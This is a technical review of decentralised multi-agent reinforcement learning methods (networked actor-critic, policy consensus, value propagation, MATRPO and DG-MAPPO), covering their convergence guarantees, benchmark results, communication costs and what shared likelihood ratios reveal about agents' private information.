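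Zhang and colleagues used step sizes of $1/t^{0.65}$ for the critics and $1/t^{0.85}$ for the policies, so the critic step is about four times the policy step after 1,000 rounds and 16 times after a million. Both step sizes shrink fast enough to dampen the noise, because their squares add up to a finite number. They also shrink slowly enough that learning never stalls, because the steps themselves add up to infinity.

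The agents reach agreement even faster. Averaging removes a fixed share of their disagreement in a typical round, while their private rewards add new disagreement in proportion to the shrinking critic step. The proof shows that the expected squared disagreement falls at least as fast as $\beta_\omega^2$.

### What the proof guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in both algorithms, if the policies stay fixed, all the critics converge with probability 1 to the parameters that a single learner would reach if it saw every reward. They also prove that if the policies learn too, the policies converge to a point where the estimated gradient is zero. This point is close to a local optimum if the linear critic can represent the team's true values well.

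The proof needs several conditions:

- **Critics.** Each is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and the actions, and no feature is redundant. The same holds for the reward model.
- **Graph.** It has to be connected on average. A link that works every tenth round is enough.
- **Weights.** The mixing matrix meets the row and column conditions described earlier, the column condition only on average.
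- **Independence.** Given the past, the weights in a round don't depend on that round's rewards. Random radio failures meet this condition. A power cut that silenced a station and also ruined its reward would not.
- **Environment.** Rewards are bounded, every policy gives every action some probability, and the agents can get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle.

In a 2019 review, Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks and holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so it doesn't show how good the policies are after a million. Later work has tried to fill both gaps. For example, *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) analyses deep critics over a finite time, assuming that the best available critic network is close to the true values for every policy.

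A local optimum can also be a poor one. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents who each choose $a$ or $b$. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and its slope in $p$ is $3q - 1$. When both probabilities are below ⅓, each agent gains by choosing $a$ less often. They settle permanently on $b$ and earn 1 instead of 2, even though they share a goal and observe everything.

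An accurate critic would not help here, because the slope above is already computed from the exact values. A controller that chose both actions together would escape the trap, but one that only trained two separate policies by following the same slope would not. The trap therefore comes from acting separately, not from decentralised training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that a large enough bonus for random behaviour removes the trap, but the agents then find the best policies for reward plus bonus instead of reward alone.

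### What the simulations showed

The larger of Zhang and colleagues' two simulations had 20 agents with two actions each, in an environment with 20 states. A full table of $Q$ values would need almost 21 million entries, but the critic in the simulation had 10 parameters. QD-learning, an older method with a convergence proof, averages full $Q$ tables between neighbours, and these become unmanageable as the team grows. Zhang and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random and each agent's mean reward for every state and joint action uniformly between 0 and 4. The communication graph was also random and changed at every step, with about four neighbours per agent on average.

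Both algorithms reached the same long-run return as centralised versions that had access to all the rewards, and they learned similar policies. The critics' estimates agreed with each other long before the policies settled, but they took longer to converge than the centralised estimates. Zhang and colleagues attribute this delay to the time information needs to cross the network.

This test is easier than its size suggests. The mean of 20 independent rewards between 0 and 4 lies between 1.5 and 2.5 for about 95% of joint actions. Many different policies therefore earn similar returns, and matching the centralised version is easier than in a task where coordination improves returns. A graph that changes at random at every step also spreads information quickly. On a fixed line of 20 agents, a reward at one end would take at least 19 rounds to affect the critic at the other end.

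The second simulation was closer to a real task. Ten robots moved in a square, and each had to reach its own landmark. A robot's reward was the negative of its distance from its landmark, minus 1 for a collision. This total was multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2 so that the robots had different priorities. Policies and critics were neural networks with one hidden layer of 24 units. Over 10 runs of 200 episodes, both algorithms came close to the returns of their centralised versions but learned a little more slowly. The second algorithm seemed to do better than the first and varied less between runs.

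The proof doesn't apply to these robots because Zhang and colleagues used neural networks and kept both step sizes constant, with the critic's ten times the policy's. The result is encouraging evidence that the method can work when some of the proof's assumptions don't hold, at least with ten agents.

### Every agent has to see everything

The main limitation of both algorithms is that they assume every agent observes the global state and the joint action, so only the rewards are private. In the second simulation, each robot knew the positions of all the others. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the original landmark task, they made the state visible to every agent.

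This requirement is hard to meet for a team that learns in the field, because the pumping stations would need to know at every step which other pumps were running. Sensors might be enough for three stations, but 200 stations would have to pass each action along the pipeline before any of them could update its critic, in addition to sharing the critic parameters. The simulations supplied the state and actions automatically. The algorithms therefore take over the controller's job of combining the rewards, but they don't specify who distributes the state and actions. In their 2019 review, Zhang and colleagues list teams with only a partial view among the open problems.

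One way to relax the assumption is to give each critic information only about nearby agents. In the model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues use, an agent's next situation depends on its own action and on the situations of its direct neighbours, so distant agents affect it only through a chain of others. If influence fades along such chains, a critic that excludes agents more than $k$ links away makes an error of at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1. With $\rho = ½$, including agents one link further away halves this bound. Extending the neighbourhood helps only up to a point, because a larger neighbourhood is harder to describe with the same number of critic parameters. The bound also depends on influence fading, which may not happen in a power grid where one fault can trip the whole network.

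Convergence also guarantees less when agents have limited views. Zhang, Shi and colleagues construct a case in which each agent's policy can depend only on its own part of the state. In this case, the gradient is zero even though at least one agent could raise the team's reward by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

### Sharing policies instead of critics

Critic parameters are only one of the things that neighbours could average.

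| Method | Neighbours average | The agent keeps | The proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked actor-critic | Critics (and, in the second algorithm, reward models and average rewards) | Rewards, policy | Linear critics, in the limit |
| Policy averaging | Policies | Rewards, critic | Linear critics of a special form, in the limit |
| Value propagation | Value networks and auxiliary networks | Rewards, policy | Smooth nonlinear networks, with a rate |

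*Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2019) reverses the first arrangement. Each agent keeps a private critic that estimates only its own future reward. It also holds a copy of a policy for the entire team, which it adjusts to increase its own reward and then averages with its neighbours' copies. Because the team's return is the sum of the agents' returns, the team's gradient is the sum of the agents' gradients, and averaging the copies combines these gradients.

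Each agent keeps its critic private because a critic reveals something about the agent's task. However, every agent ends up with the policy that all the others use, and because this policy covers the whole team, it needs more parameters as the team grows. The agents must still see the global state and all the actions.

Testing each agent's copy directly would also require the whole team to follow agent 1's copy for a while, then agent 2's, and so on. Zhang and Zavlanos avoid this by having every agent follow one fixed exploratory policy throughout training and using the resulting data to estimate how well each copy would perform. They prove that the copies eventually agree and converge to a point where an approximate gradient is zero.

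Zhang and Zavlanos tested the method on six dispatch centres in a two-by-three grid, which sent vehicles to each other to meet fluctuating demand. Each centre's penalty was the cube of its shortfall. Over five runs, the agents' copies of the policy converged, and those of agents 1 and 3 improved. Agent 2's copy got worse, which they attribute to the method finding only a local optimum. Since they scored each copy by having the whole network follow it, agent 2 probably started with a better policy than the one the team agreed on. They didn't compare the method with a centralised version, so the test doesn't show how much the team lost by decentralising.

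In *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), neighbours average their rewards, one number at a time, without sharing critics or policies. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, they exchange on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ numbers, compared with $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an earlier method that shares critics with $d$ parameters. Leaving constants aside, at an error of 0.01 sharing rewards takes less communication only if the critic has more than about 2,200 parameters. Many neural networks are that large, but the critics in the paper's simulation with 20 agents had 10 parameters.

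### Value propagation

The actor-critic algorithms of 2018 use each step of experience once and then discard it, because the critic has to evaluate the current policies. In *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Mannor and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to reuse old experience. They return to discounted rewards and add a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for keeping action choices random.

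A single choice shows how the bonus helps. Suppose one agent picks between rewards of 2 and 1, with $\lambda = 1$. The best policy under the bonus picks the first with probability 0.73. Now subtract the logarithm of each action's probability from its reward: 2 + 0.31 and 1 + 1.31 both come to 2.31, which is the value of the situation. For a team over time, the corresponding equation is

$$V(s) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') - \lambda\sum_i \log\pi^i(s,a^i).$$

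The equation should hold for every joint action, including those the current policies would rarely choose, so the agents can check it against any past record. They adjust the values and policies to reduce the squared difference between its two sides.

Qu and colleagues treat the equation as exact for a team of separate policies, but it is exact only if the right-hand side, without its last term, is a sum of one term per agent. The same restriction limited VDN. In the two-agent game above, the payoffs for matching choices add up to 3 and those for differing choices add up to 0, so no pair of separate policies can satisfy the equation. The agents can still make the gap between its two sides small, but the policies that make it smallest may not be the best ones.

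Each agent has a policy network, a network for the value $V$, and an auxiliary network. Chance variation in the next state inflates the squared gap even when the values are right, and the agents use the auxiliary network to estimate and subtract this excess. In each iteration, they train the auxiliary networks on a batch of old records, then train the value and policy networks. Neighbours combine their value and auxiliary parameters, with a correction that builds up from past differences between these parameters, but keep their policies private.

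Qu and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, even with nonlinear networks. This is stronger than the 2018 guarantee, which gave no rate and covered only linear critics. But the batch size must grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so four times as many iterations need eight times as many samples. The networks must also be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU units that Zhang and colleagues used in their robots.

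In random environments with 10 and 20 agents, value propagation reached almost the same return as a centralised version, though the centralised version learned faster. Subtracting 1% or 10% of the estimated chance variation worked better than subtracting none or all of it. In a landmark task with 8 and 16 robots, value propagation learned much faster than a version without messages. It also collected more reward than the 2018 actor-critic, which Qu and colleagues had adapted to discounted rewards. They suggest that value propagation did better than the actor-critic because it reuses old data.

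Qu and colleagues also tried policies that saw only their own robot and its neighbours. These did worse than policies with the full view but better than robots that saw everything and exchanged no messages. In this task, communication during training helped more than a complete view. The researchers describe the restriction only for the policies, so the value networks may still have received the whole state.

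Another way to learn from data that different policies produced is to reweight it. *A Multi-Agent Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the averaging of critics and adds a second round of messages about probabilities. The weight for each record is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the joint action under the policies the agents want to evaluate divided by its probability under the policies that produced the record. No agent knows this ratio, but it is the product of one ratio per agent, so its logarithm is a sum that the agents can find by averaging with their neighbours. If three agents have ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1, their logarithms average 0.0257, and multiplying by three and taking the exponential gives the joint ratio of 1.08. At every step of learning, the agents have to repeat this averaging until they agree.

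## Can agents coordinate by sharing only probability ratios?

Agents that average critics or policies must share parameters with their neighbours, and most such methods also assume that every agent observes the full state. Multi-agent trust region policy optimisation (MATRPO), which Li and He proposed in 2020, removes both requirements. Each agent keeps its observations, rewards, critic and policy parameters private. It shares only a likelihood ratio, which shows how much more or less likely its proposed policy update would make each action.

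### The single-agent rule

MATRPO extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method for one agent. The agent collects a batch of experience with its old policy and then looks for a new policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline{D}_{KL}(\pi_{old},\pi)\le\delta.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Under the old policy, the robot goes left or right with probability ½ each, and the advantages are +3 for left and −3 for right. If the new policy goes left with probability 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the objective is ½ × 1.2 × 3 − ½ × 0.8 × 3 = 0.6.

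This formula alone would make the robot always go left, but the advantages describe the old policy and no longer hold in some situations that a very different policy would reach. The second condition therefore limits how far the policy can move. $\overline{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. Raising the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.02. With a limit of 0.003, which Li and He use in one of their tasks, the robot can raise it only to about 0.54. The policies within the limit make up the *trust region*. MAPPO's clipping also limits how far the policy can move, but more crudely.

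*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that the return never falls if each update maximises the objective minus a large enough penalty for changing the policy. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a limit, $\delta$, on the average change, which allows larger steps but loses the guarantee. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), these steps still usually improve the policy, and the largest possible drop in return depends on $\delta$.

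### Splitting the team's objective

The advantage of a team's joint action is the sum of the agents' private advantages, $A^1 + \dots + A^N$. The likelihood ratio $\rho$ of the joint action is the product of the agents' separate ratios. Agent $i$ has access to $A^i$ but can't compute its share of the objective, $\rho A^i$, because $\rho$ depends on how all the others are changing their policies.

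Li and He get around this by giving each agent a model of the whole team's policy. The model has one part for each agent's action, and the agent uses only its own part when it acts. Let $\rho^i$ be the joint ratio according to agent $i$'s model. If all the models assign the same ratio to every agent's action, then $\rho^i = \rho$ for everyone, and

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\rho^i A^i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\rho\sum_i A^i\Big].$$

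The left side is a sum of terms that the agents can compute separately, and the right side is the team's objective. Suppose two pumping stations took a joint action with private advantages of 3 for station 1 and −1 for station 2. Based on its own advantage alone, station 1 would make this action more likely, and station 2 would make it less likely. If they agree on a ratio of 1.1, their terms are 3.3 and −1.1, which add up to 1.1 times the team's advantage of 2.

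The drawback of this method is that every agent has to model every other agent's actions as well as its own. Twelve agents therefore maintain 144 action models between them, but use only 12 of those to choose their actions.

### Reaching agreement one link at a time

The agents reach agreement using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for parties that each have a private objective but must settle on common values. Li and He chose a version in which one randomly selected link is active at a time. The agents agree on the logarithms of the ratios, which leads to a simple update formula.

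For every sampled action, a link has a target and a price. When the link becomes active, the agents at its two ends do the following:

1. Each chooses the log-ratio that best serves its own advantage, allowing for the price and for a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on moving away from the target.
2. They send each other their choices and set the new target halfway between them.
3. They raise the price by $\beta/2$ times the gap between their choices. The agent that wanted the higher ratio pays this price for each unit of log-ratio, and the other agent receives it.

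In the example of the two stations, let $x$ be the log-ratio, and let each station bear a cost of $5x^2$ as a simple stand-in for the trust region. Alone, station 1 would maximise $3x - 5x^2$ and choose 0.3, while station 2 would choose −0.1. The best common value is 0.1. With $\beta = 10$ and everything starting at zero, the exchanges go like this:

| Exchange | Station 1's choice | Station 2's choice | New target | New price |
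|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |

At a price of 2, station 1's advantage of 3 is effectively 3 − 2 = 1, and station 2's advantage of −1 is effectively −1 + 2 = 1. Both stations now act as if they had the team's mean advantage.

In a larger team, each agent adds up the dual variables and targets from all its links, so agreement spreads through the graph. The agents don't need to exchange messages synchronously, and the revised version of the paper notes that this form of ADMM tolerates random communication failures. They do need matching records, because a ratio is useful only if the neighbour can match it to the right time step.

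### Where proof gives way to approximation

The split is exact when every agent sees the state and the agents agree fully. ADMM is also proven to converge on convex problems, which have no inferior local optima, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of exchanges. MATRPO departs from these conditions in several ways.

**Observations replace the state.** In 2020, Li and He substituted each agent's observation $o^i$ for the state and called the result an approximation. Their journal version, *Multiagent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2024), gives a theorem for "sufficient" observations, meaning that each agent's observation predicts its reward and the next state of the whole system as well as the true state would. A robot that can't see behind a hill fails this test if anything important is happening there.

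Limited views also cause a problem with the agreement itself. Suppose station 1 has a pressure gauge that station 2 can't read. Full agreement requires

$$\frac{\pi^1(\text{run}\mid o^1)}{\pi^1_{old}(\text{run}\mid o^1)} = \frac{\pi^2(\text{run}\mid o^2)}{\pi^2_{old}(\text{run}\mid o^2)},$$

where both sides refer to station 1's action. The right side can't depend on the gauge, so the left side can't either. Station 1 may become more likely to run its pump at every pressure, but it can't learn to run it more at high pressure and less at low pressure. Perfect agreement would therefore stop an agent from learning to use information that only it has. In practice, the agents stop after a limited number of exchanges, and the remaining disagreement leaves some room for such learning.

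Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that Li and He force the same ratio on all agents. This overstates the restriction. The agents must agree on the ratio for each action, but station 1's action can have a different ratio from station 2's. The objection does have some merit when the agents have different observations.

The $N$ agents split the trust region equally. Each may change its model by at most $\delta/N$, which keeps the team's total change within $\delta$. This limit is stricter than necessary. If the agents' models start the same and stay in agreement, each model changes by as much as the whole team's policy, so the team is also held to $\delta/N$. With $\delta$ fixed, a team of 12 takes steps half as long as a team of 3. Kuba and colleagues also criticise this limit as unsuitable for large teams. Li and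 He avoided the slowdown by setting $\delta/N$ directly, to 0.003 for navigation and 0.001 for treasure collection, but later found that 0.003 harmed performance in their teams of 6 and 12.

Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the agents replace each ratio with a linear approximation around the old policy. For a joint action, they add the ratios' changes from 1 instead of multiplying the ratios. If each of 12 ratios were 1.1, the approximation would give 2.2, while the true product is 3.14. The trust region prevents changes of that size. At a limit of 0.001, a typical joint ratio is within about 5% of 1, where the approximation is very accurate. Linearisation is therefore a much smaller problem than the missing state. The agents also check agreement only on the actions they sampled. Li and He acknowledge that the algorithm may converge to a stationary point that is not optimal.

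MATRPO therefore doesn't inherit a guarantee that every update improves the team's return. Kuba and colleagues obtained one for a different method, in which agents update their policies in sequence. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) derives another for IPPO and MAPPO. So a team can have an improvement guarantee without agreeing on ratios.

### What the experiments showed

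Li and He first tested MATRPO on two tasks in a simulated world of moving particles. Cooperative navigation, the familiar landmark task, had 3 or 6 agents. Treasure collection had 8 or 12, divided into hunters, which gathered coloured treasures, and banks, where the hunters deposited them. The communication graph was a ring, so each agent had two neighbours. Li and He ran 500 policy updates with each of five random seeds, using 10,000 time steps per update.

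The experiments compared MATRPO with a fully centralised TRPO and with independent TRPO, in which each agent maximised its own reward. MATRPO did about as well as the centralised method except in the three-agent navigation task, where the centralised method came close to the best possible result. Independent TRPO generally did poorly, and in treasure collection it got worse as training went on.

The failure of independent learning here is little evidence for MATRPO's particular way of sharing information. Li and He had changed the rewards so that only agent 1 was rewarded for covering landmarks, and only the banks for treasure. The other agents received only penalties for collisions. An independent hunter therefore had no reason to hunt, and the hunters learned to stay away from each other. Any method that gave the hunters information about the banks' rewards might have fixed this.

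The 2020 comparison also lacked a CTDE method and any other networked training method. The revised version added one of each, MAPPO and the networked actor-critic of Zhang and colleagues. MATRPO performed about as well as MAPPO on the particle tasks, and it learned faster and more steadily than the networked actor-critic, which has no trust region.

The revised version also includes four StarCraft maps, with teams of 5 to 10 units. These are a better test of limited views than the navigation task, because each unit sees only what is within its sight range, while an agent in the navigation task observes nearly the full state. Li and He again gave the reward to only one agent.

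| StarCraft map | Team size | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | MATRPO and MAPPO both won over 95% of games |
| 3s5z | 8 | MATRPO and MAPPO both won over 95% of games |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | MATRPO won over 80% and did slightly better than MAPPO |
| MMM2 | 10 | MATRPO won about 60%; MAPPO did better |

On all four maps, MATRPO beat independent TRPO and the networked actor-critic. Its results on the first three maps are impressive given that MAPPO had a shared reward, global observations and shared network parameters. They are good evidence that agents with different views can learn to coordinate through ratios. However, the experiments lack a simpler baseline in which independent learners first average their rewards with their neighbours. Without it, they can't show how much of MATRPO's success comes from the agreement on ratios and how much from the hunters learning indirectly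 that treasure is valuable.

Li and He claim that MATRPO can handle large problems, but they tested it on teams of at most 12 agents, even in the revised version of their paper.

### How much do the agents send?

A likelihood ratio is a single number, which makes MATRPO's messages sound small. But the agents have to agree on the ratio of every agent's action at every sampled time step. With 12 agents and 10,000 time steps, one message contains 120,000 numbers. Li and He's table of settings gives 500 ADMM exchanges per policy update for this team, so each update sends

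$$12 \times 10{,}000 \times 500 = 60\text{ million}$$

numbers in each direction, summed over all links. The same calculation for the other teams gives:

| Task | Agents | ADMM exchanges per update | Numbers sent in each direction, all links | Average sent by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 100 | 3 million | 2 million |
| Navigation | 6 | 150 | 9 million | 3 million |
| Treasure collection | 8 | 200 | 16 million | 4 million |
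| Treasure collection | 12 | 500 | 60 million | 10 million |

Traffic grows faster than the number of agents, because larger teams need longer messages and Li and He also gave them more exchanges. Going from 8 agents to 12 nearly quadruples the total traffic. Fewer exchanges would reduce traffic, but Li and He found that performance generally improved with more exchanges until it levelled off.

With 12 agents, the traffic in both directions totals 120 million numbers per update. At four bytes each, that is 480 megabytes, or 240 gigabytes over 500 updates. Li and He ran the simulations reported in the revised version on a single desktop computer, where messages between agents don't use a network. This traffic could be too much for the short-range radio links that motivate much of this research.

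A central controller would probably need less communication than MATRPO. For each update, it would collect 120,000 records, one per agent per time step, each containing an observation, an action and a reward. The positions and velocities of 12 agents come to 48 numbers, so a record that also covers the treasures would probably contain about 100. The controller would then receive about 12 million numbers, compared with the 120 million that MATRPO's agents send, or 1,000 per record. It would also send back the new policies, which are small by comparison. All of this traffic would pass through one machine, but the average agent in MATRPO already sends 10 million numbers and receives as many.

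Averaging the rewards would also require less communication. On a ring of 12 agents with Metropolis weights, 50 rounds of averaging reduce the disagreement to less than 1% of its starting value. Over 10,000 time steps, the agents would send 12 million numbers in total, counting both directions on each link. However, they would reveal their rewards to their neighbours.

The agents also need each other's actions, including those of agents they have no link to. The revised version calls the joint action the only global information required and says that observing it is not a restrictive assumption in many cooperative tasks. Sharing the actions adds only 110,000 numbers per agent and update in a team of 12, but on a ring some of them must cross six links. The simulator supplied the actions to Li and He's agents automatically.

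### What do the ratios reveal?

The revised version drops Li and He's claim that likelihood ratios contain no private information, but it still points out that agents don't have to transmit their observations, rewards or policy parameters. However, each agent computes its ratios from these, so a neighbour may be able to infer private information from the ratios. In the pumping-station example, station 1's first choice was 0.15, and a neighbour that knew the cost formula could multiply it by 20 to get station 1's private advantage of 3.

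The derivations that follow are not Li and He's, although they use only the definition of the ratio and the published update formula.

**Ratios can reveal a policy's probabilities.** Suppose a household either charges its car or waits. In a given situation, it charges with probability $p$, and its proposed new policy has ratios $r_c$ for charging and $r_w$ for waiting. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w = 1$, and therefore

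$$p = \frac{1 - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

If the ratios are 1.3 for charging and 0.9 for not charging, the household has been charging with probability 0.25 and now proposes 0.325. Each message contains the ratio only for the action the household took, so the neighbour has to see the same situation at least twice, once with each action. A neighbour that knows the household's actions could also estimate $p$ by counting them, but the ratios give $p$ exactly.

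**The first message is a scaled linear function of the private advantages.** Let $A$ be the list of the agent's advantages for the $M$ sampled steps. Let $J_n$ be the table that shows how the log-probability of agent $n$'s action at each step responds to each parameter of the sender's model. $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. When prices and targets start at zero, Li and He's formula for the first change in the parameters reduces to

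$$\Delta\theta = c\,H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m J_m^{T} A.$$

The positive number $c$ stretches or shrinks the step until it ends exactly at the edge of the trust region. The log-ratios that the agent sends for agent $n$'s actions are $J_n\Delta\theta$, so

$$\ell_n = c\,K_n A,\qquad K_n = \frac{1}{M}\,J_n H^{-1}\sum_m J_m^{T}.$$

The table $K_n$ depends on the sender's policy, observations and actions but not on its rewards, which affect the message only through $A$ and $c$. Doubling every advantage halves $c$, so the message stays the same. The neighbour therefore learns about the relative sizes of the advantages but not their absolute size.

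Suppose the household faces two equally common situations, evening and night, and charges with probability ½ in both. A separate parameter sets the probability in each situation through a logistic curve. Charging is worth 3 less to the household than waiting in the evening, and 4 more at night. Leaving aside its models of other households, the formula gives a parameter change proportional to −3 for the evening and 4 for the night. With a limit of 0.003, the messages are:

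| | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Private advantage of charging over waiting | −3 | 4 |
| Log-ratio for charging | −0.066 | 0.088 |
| Log-ratio for waiting | 0.066 | −0.088 |

The neighbour can infer from −0.066 and 0.088 that the household's preferences are in the ratio −3 to 4. It therefore learns that the household dislikes charging in the evening, and how strong that dislike is compared with its liking for charging at night. If there were only one situation, the length of the step would be fixed and the neighbour would learn only which action the household prefers.

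The household also sends ratios for its neighbours' actions. These show which of those actions raise the household's own reward. For competing companies, this information could be more sensitive than anything about their own actions.

An observer would need to know $K_n$ to recover the full list of advantages, and this requires the sender's policy parameters and observations. The observer would also need one advantage of known size to set the scale. The sampled steps must affect the parameters in sufficiently different ways, or several lists of advantages would produce the same message. The size of Li and He's networks doesn't rule out recovery, since the connections between their two hidden layers alone have 16,384 weights, compared with 10,000 samples. Recovering the rewards would also require the sender's critic, because each advantage combines rewards with the critic's estimates.

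Later messages are harder to interpret. Once an agent has used its other link, its choices also reflect that link's prices and targets, which the first neighbour doesn't know. On a ring, if an agent's two neighbours shared their information, they would know the prices and targets on both of its links and could subtract their effects.

An honest-but-curious neighbour may already have much of what it needs. It knows the sender's actions, and in the navigation task it can work out most of the sender's observation from its own. It mainly lacks the sender's policy network, but if all the agents start training from the same known network, it has that too for the first update.

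## Do agents trained without a centre perform as well?

On simulated benchmarks, agents trained without a controller often score about as well as those trained with one. MATRPO came close to MAPPO on most StarCraft maps, and newer methods have matched centralised training in teams of up to 25 agents. The controller's effect is harder to judge from these results, because the compared teams usually differ in other ways too, such as whether they can exchange messages while acting.

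### Estimating the global state from messages

The networked actor-critic of 2018 needs every agent to see the global state. DG-MAPPO (distributed graph-attention MAPPO), which Shaik and colleagues presented in January 2026, lets the agents estimate that state from their neighbours' messages. At every time step:

1. Agent $i$ encodes its observation as a list of numbers $h_i$ and sends the list to its neighbours.
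2. A small attention network gives a score $s_{ij}$ to each neighbour's list and to the agent's own. The agent turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces its list with the weighted average, passed through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:
$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad h_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j\Big).$$
3. The agents repeat these two steps. Each repetition is a *hop*, because it carries information one link further. The standard number of hops equals the number of agents, which is enough to cross any connected graph.
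4. The agent joins the final list to its own observation. Its policy uses both to choose an action, and its critic uses both to estimate the team's return.

After collecting a batch of experience, each agent trains its own critic on the team's reward and its own policy with MAPPO's clipped objective. It also trains its attention network, with a penalty if its final list differs from its neighbours' lists. Neighbours then average the parameters of their attention networks, but not those of their policies or critics.

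Suppose three robots stand in a line and only robot 3 sees an obstacle. It sends a 1, and the others hold 0. If robot 2 gives a score of 2 to robot 3's message and 0 to the other two, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Leaving aside $\sigma$, robot 2 holds 0.79 after one hop, compared with 0.33 under a plain average. Robot 1 still holds 0. If it weights itself and robot 2 equally in the second hop, it ends up with 0.39. With attention, an important message therefore fades less over several rounds of averaging.

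Each agent averages its attention network with those of its neighbours, giving every network equal weight. On an irregular graph, this favours well-connected agents, as in the earlier example where three rewards averaged to 3.43 instead of 4. The bias probably matters little here, because the agents need similar networks rather than an exact mean.

### DG-MAPPO's results

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, sees only what is nearby, and fights alongside its teammates against the game's built-in AI. Shaik and colleagues compared DG-MAPPO with three CTDE methods on ten of its maps. HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO in which agents update their policies one after another, and MAT-Dec is based on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. On the three easy maps, DG-MAPPO won every game. These are the win rates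 in per cent on the other seven, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Map | Agents | MAPPO | MAT-Dec | HAPPO | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 88.2 (6.2) | 83.1 (4.6) | 77.5 (7.2) | 88.7 (4.7) |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 93.8 (3.5) | 95.0 (4.6) | 86.2 (4.4) | 95.0 (4.1) |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.3 (5.8) | 100 (2.0) | 87.5 (6.7) | 100 (1.4) |
| 25m | 25 | 100 (2.7) | 86.9 (5.6) | 95.0 (2.0) | 95.3 (3.1) |
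| MMM2 | 10 | 81.8 (10.1) | 91.2 (5.3) | 88.8 (2.0) | 98.9 (1.2) |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.4 (5.7) | 93.8 (4.7) | 76.2 (3.1) | 95.0 (2.7) |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.3 (19.4) | 85.3 (7.5) | 82.8 (21.2) | 91.9 (10.7) |

DG-MAPPO came first or tied for first everywhere except on 25m, where MAPPO won. Many of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, so it is safer to conclude that DG-MAPPO performs as well as CTDE methods than that it performs better.

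The baselines' StarCraft scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because Shaik and colleagues took them from the literature instead of rerunning the methods. They describe these as the strongest reported results, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) lists a median of 90% for MAPPO on MMM2, where the table above has 81.8%. The higher score would reduce DG-MAPPO's lead over MAPPO on this map from 17 points to 9. Training budgets may also differ. DG-MAPPO trained on MMM2 for 30 million steps, while Yu and colleagues stopped their MAPPO runs at convergence or 10 million steps.

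In a second test, Shaik and colleagues cut the range from 9 units to 4 on two hard maps, so that each agent had fewer neighbours. With a single hop, DG-MAPPO won 77% of games on 6h_vs_8z and 91% on MMM2. With as many hops as agents, it won 84% and 93%, and it did almost as well with half as many hops. These are good results with limited communication, although the graph was still fairly dense, with about half the team as direct neighbours of each agent. The test included no CTDE baselines at the shorter range.

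The other two benchmarks have one task each. In the Google Research Football task, three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. DG-MAPPO's learning curve was similar to those of the CTDE methods. Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot body among several agents. In this task, six agents each controlled one joint of a running two-legged body and could exchange messages only with the agents at adjacent joints. With one hop, the agents reached returns comparable to those of the CTDE methods. With three hops, they learned about as fast as the CTDE methods, and with six they overtook them. Shaik and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of final scores. The MuJoCo comparison is fairer than the StarCraft one in one respect, because they ran the MuJoCo baselines themselves with the original settings.

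### What DG-MAPPO's agents have that the others lack

DG-MAPPO's agents exchange messages before every action, while the CTDE agents don't communicate when they act. A DG-MAPPO unit can therefore respond to an enemy that only a distant teammate sees, which a MAPPO unit can't do however well it is trained centrally. In the standard version, a team of 25 would complete 25 rounds of messages before each move. The simulator pauses until these rounds finish, but if each round took 20 milliseconds over a radio link, a decision would take half a second.

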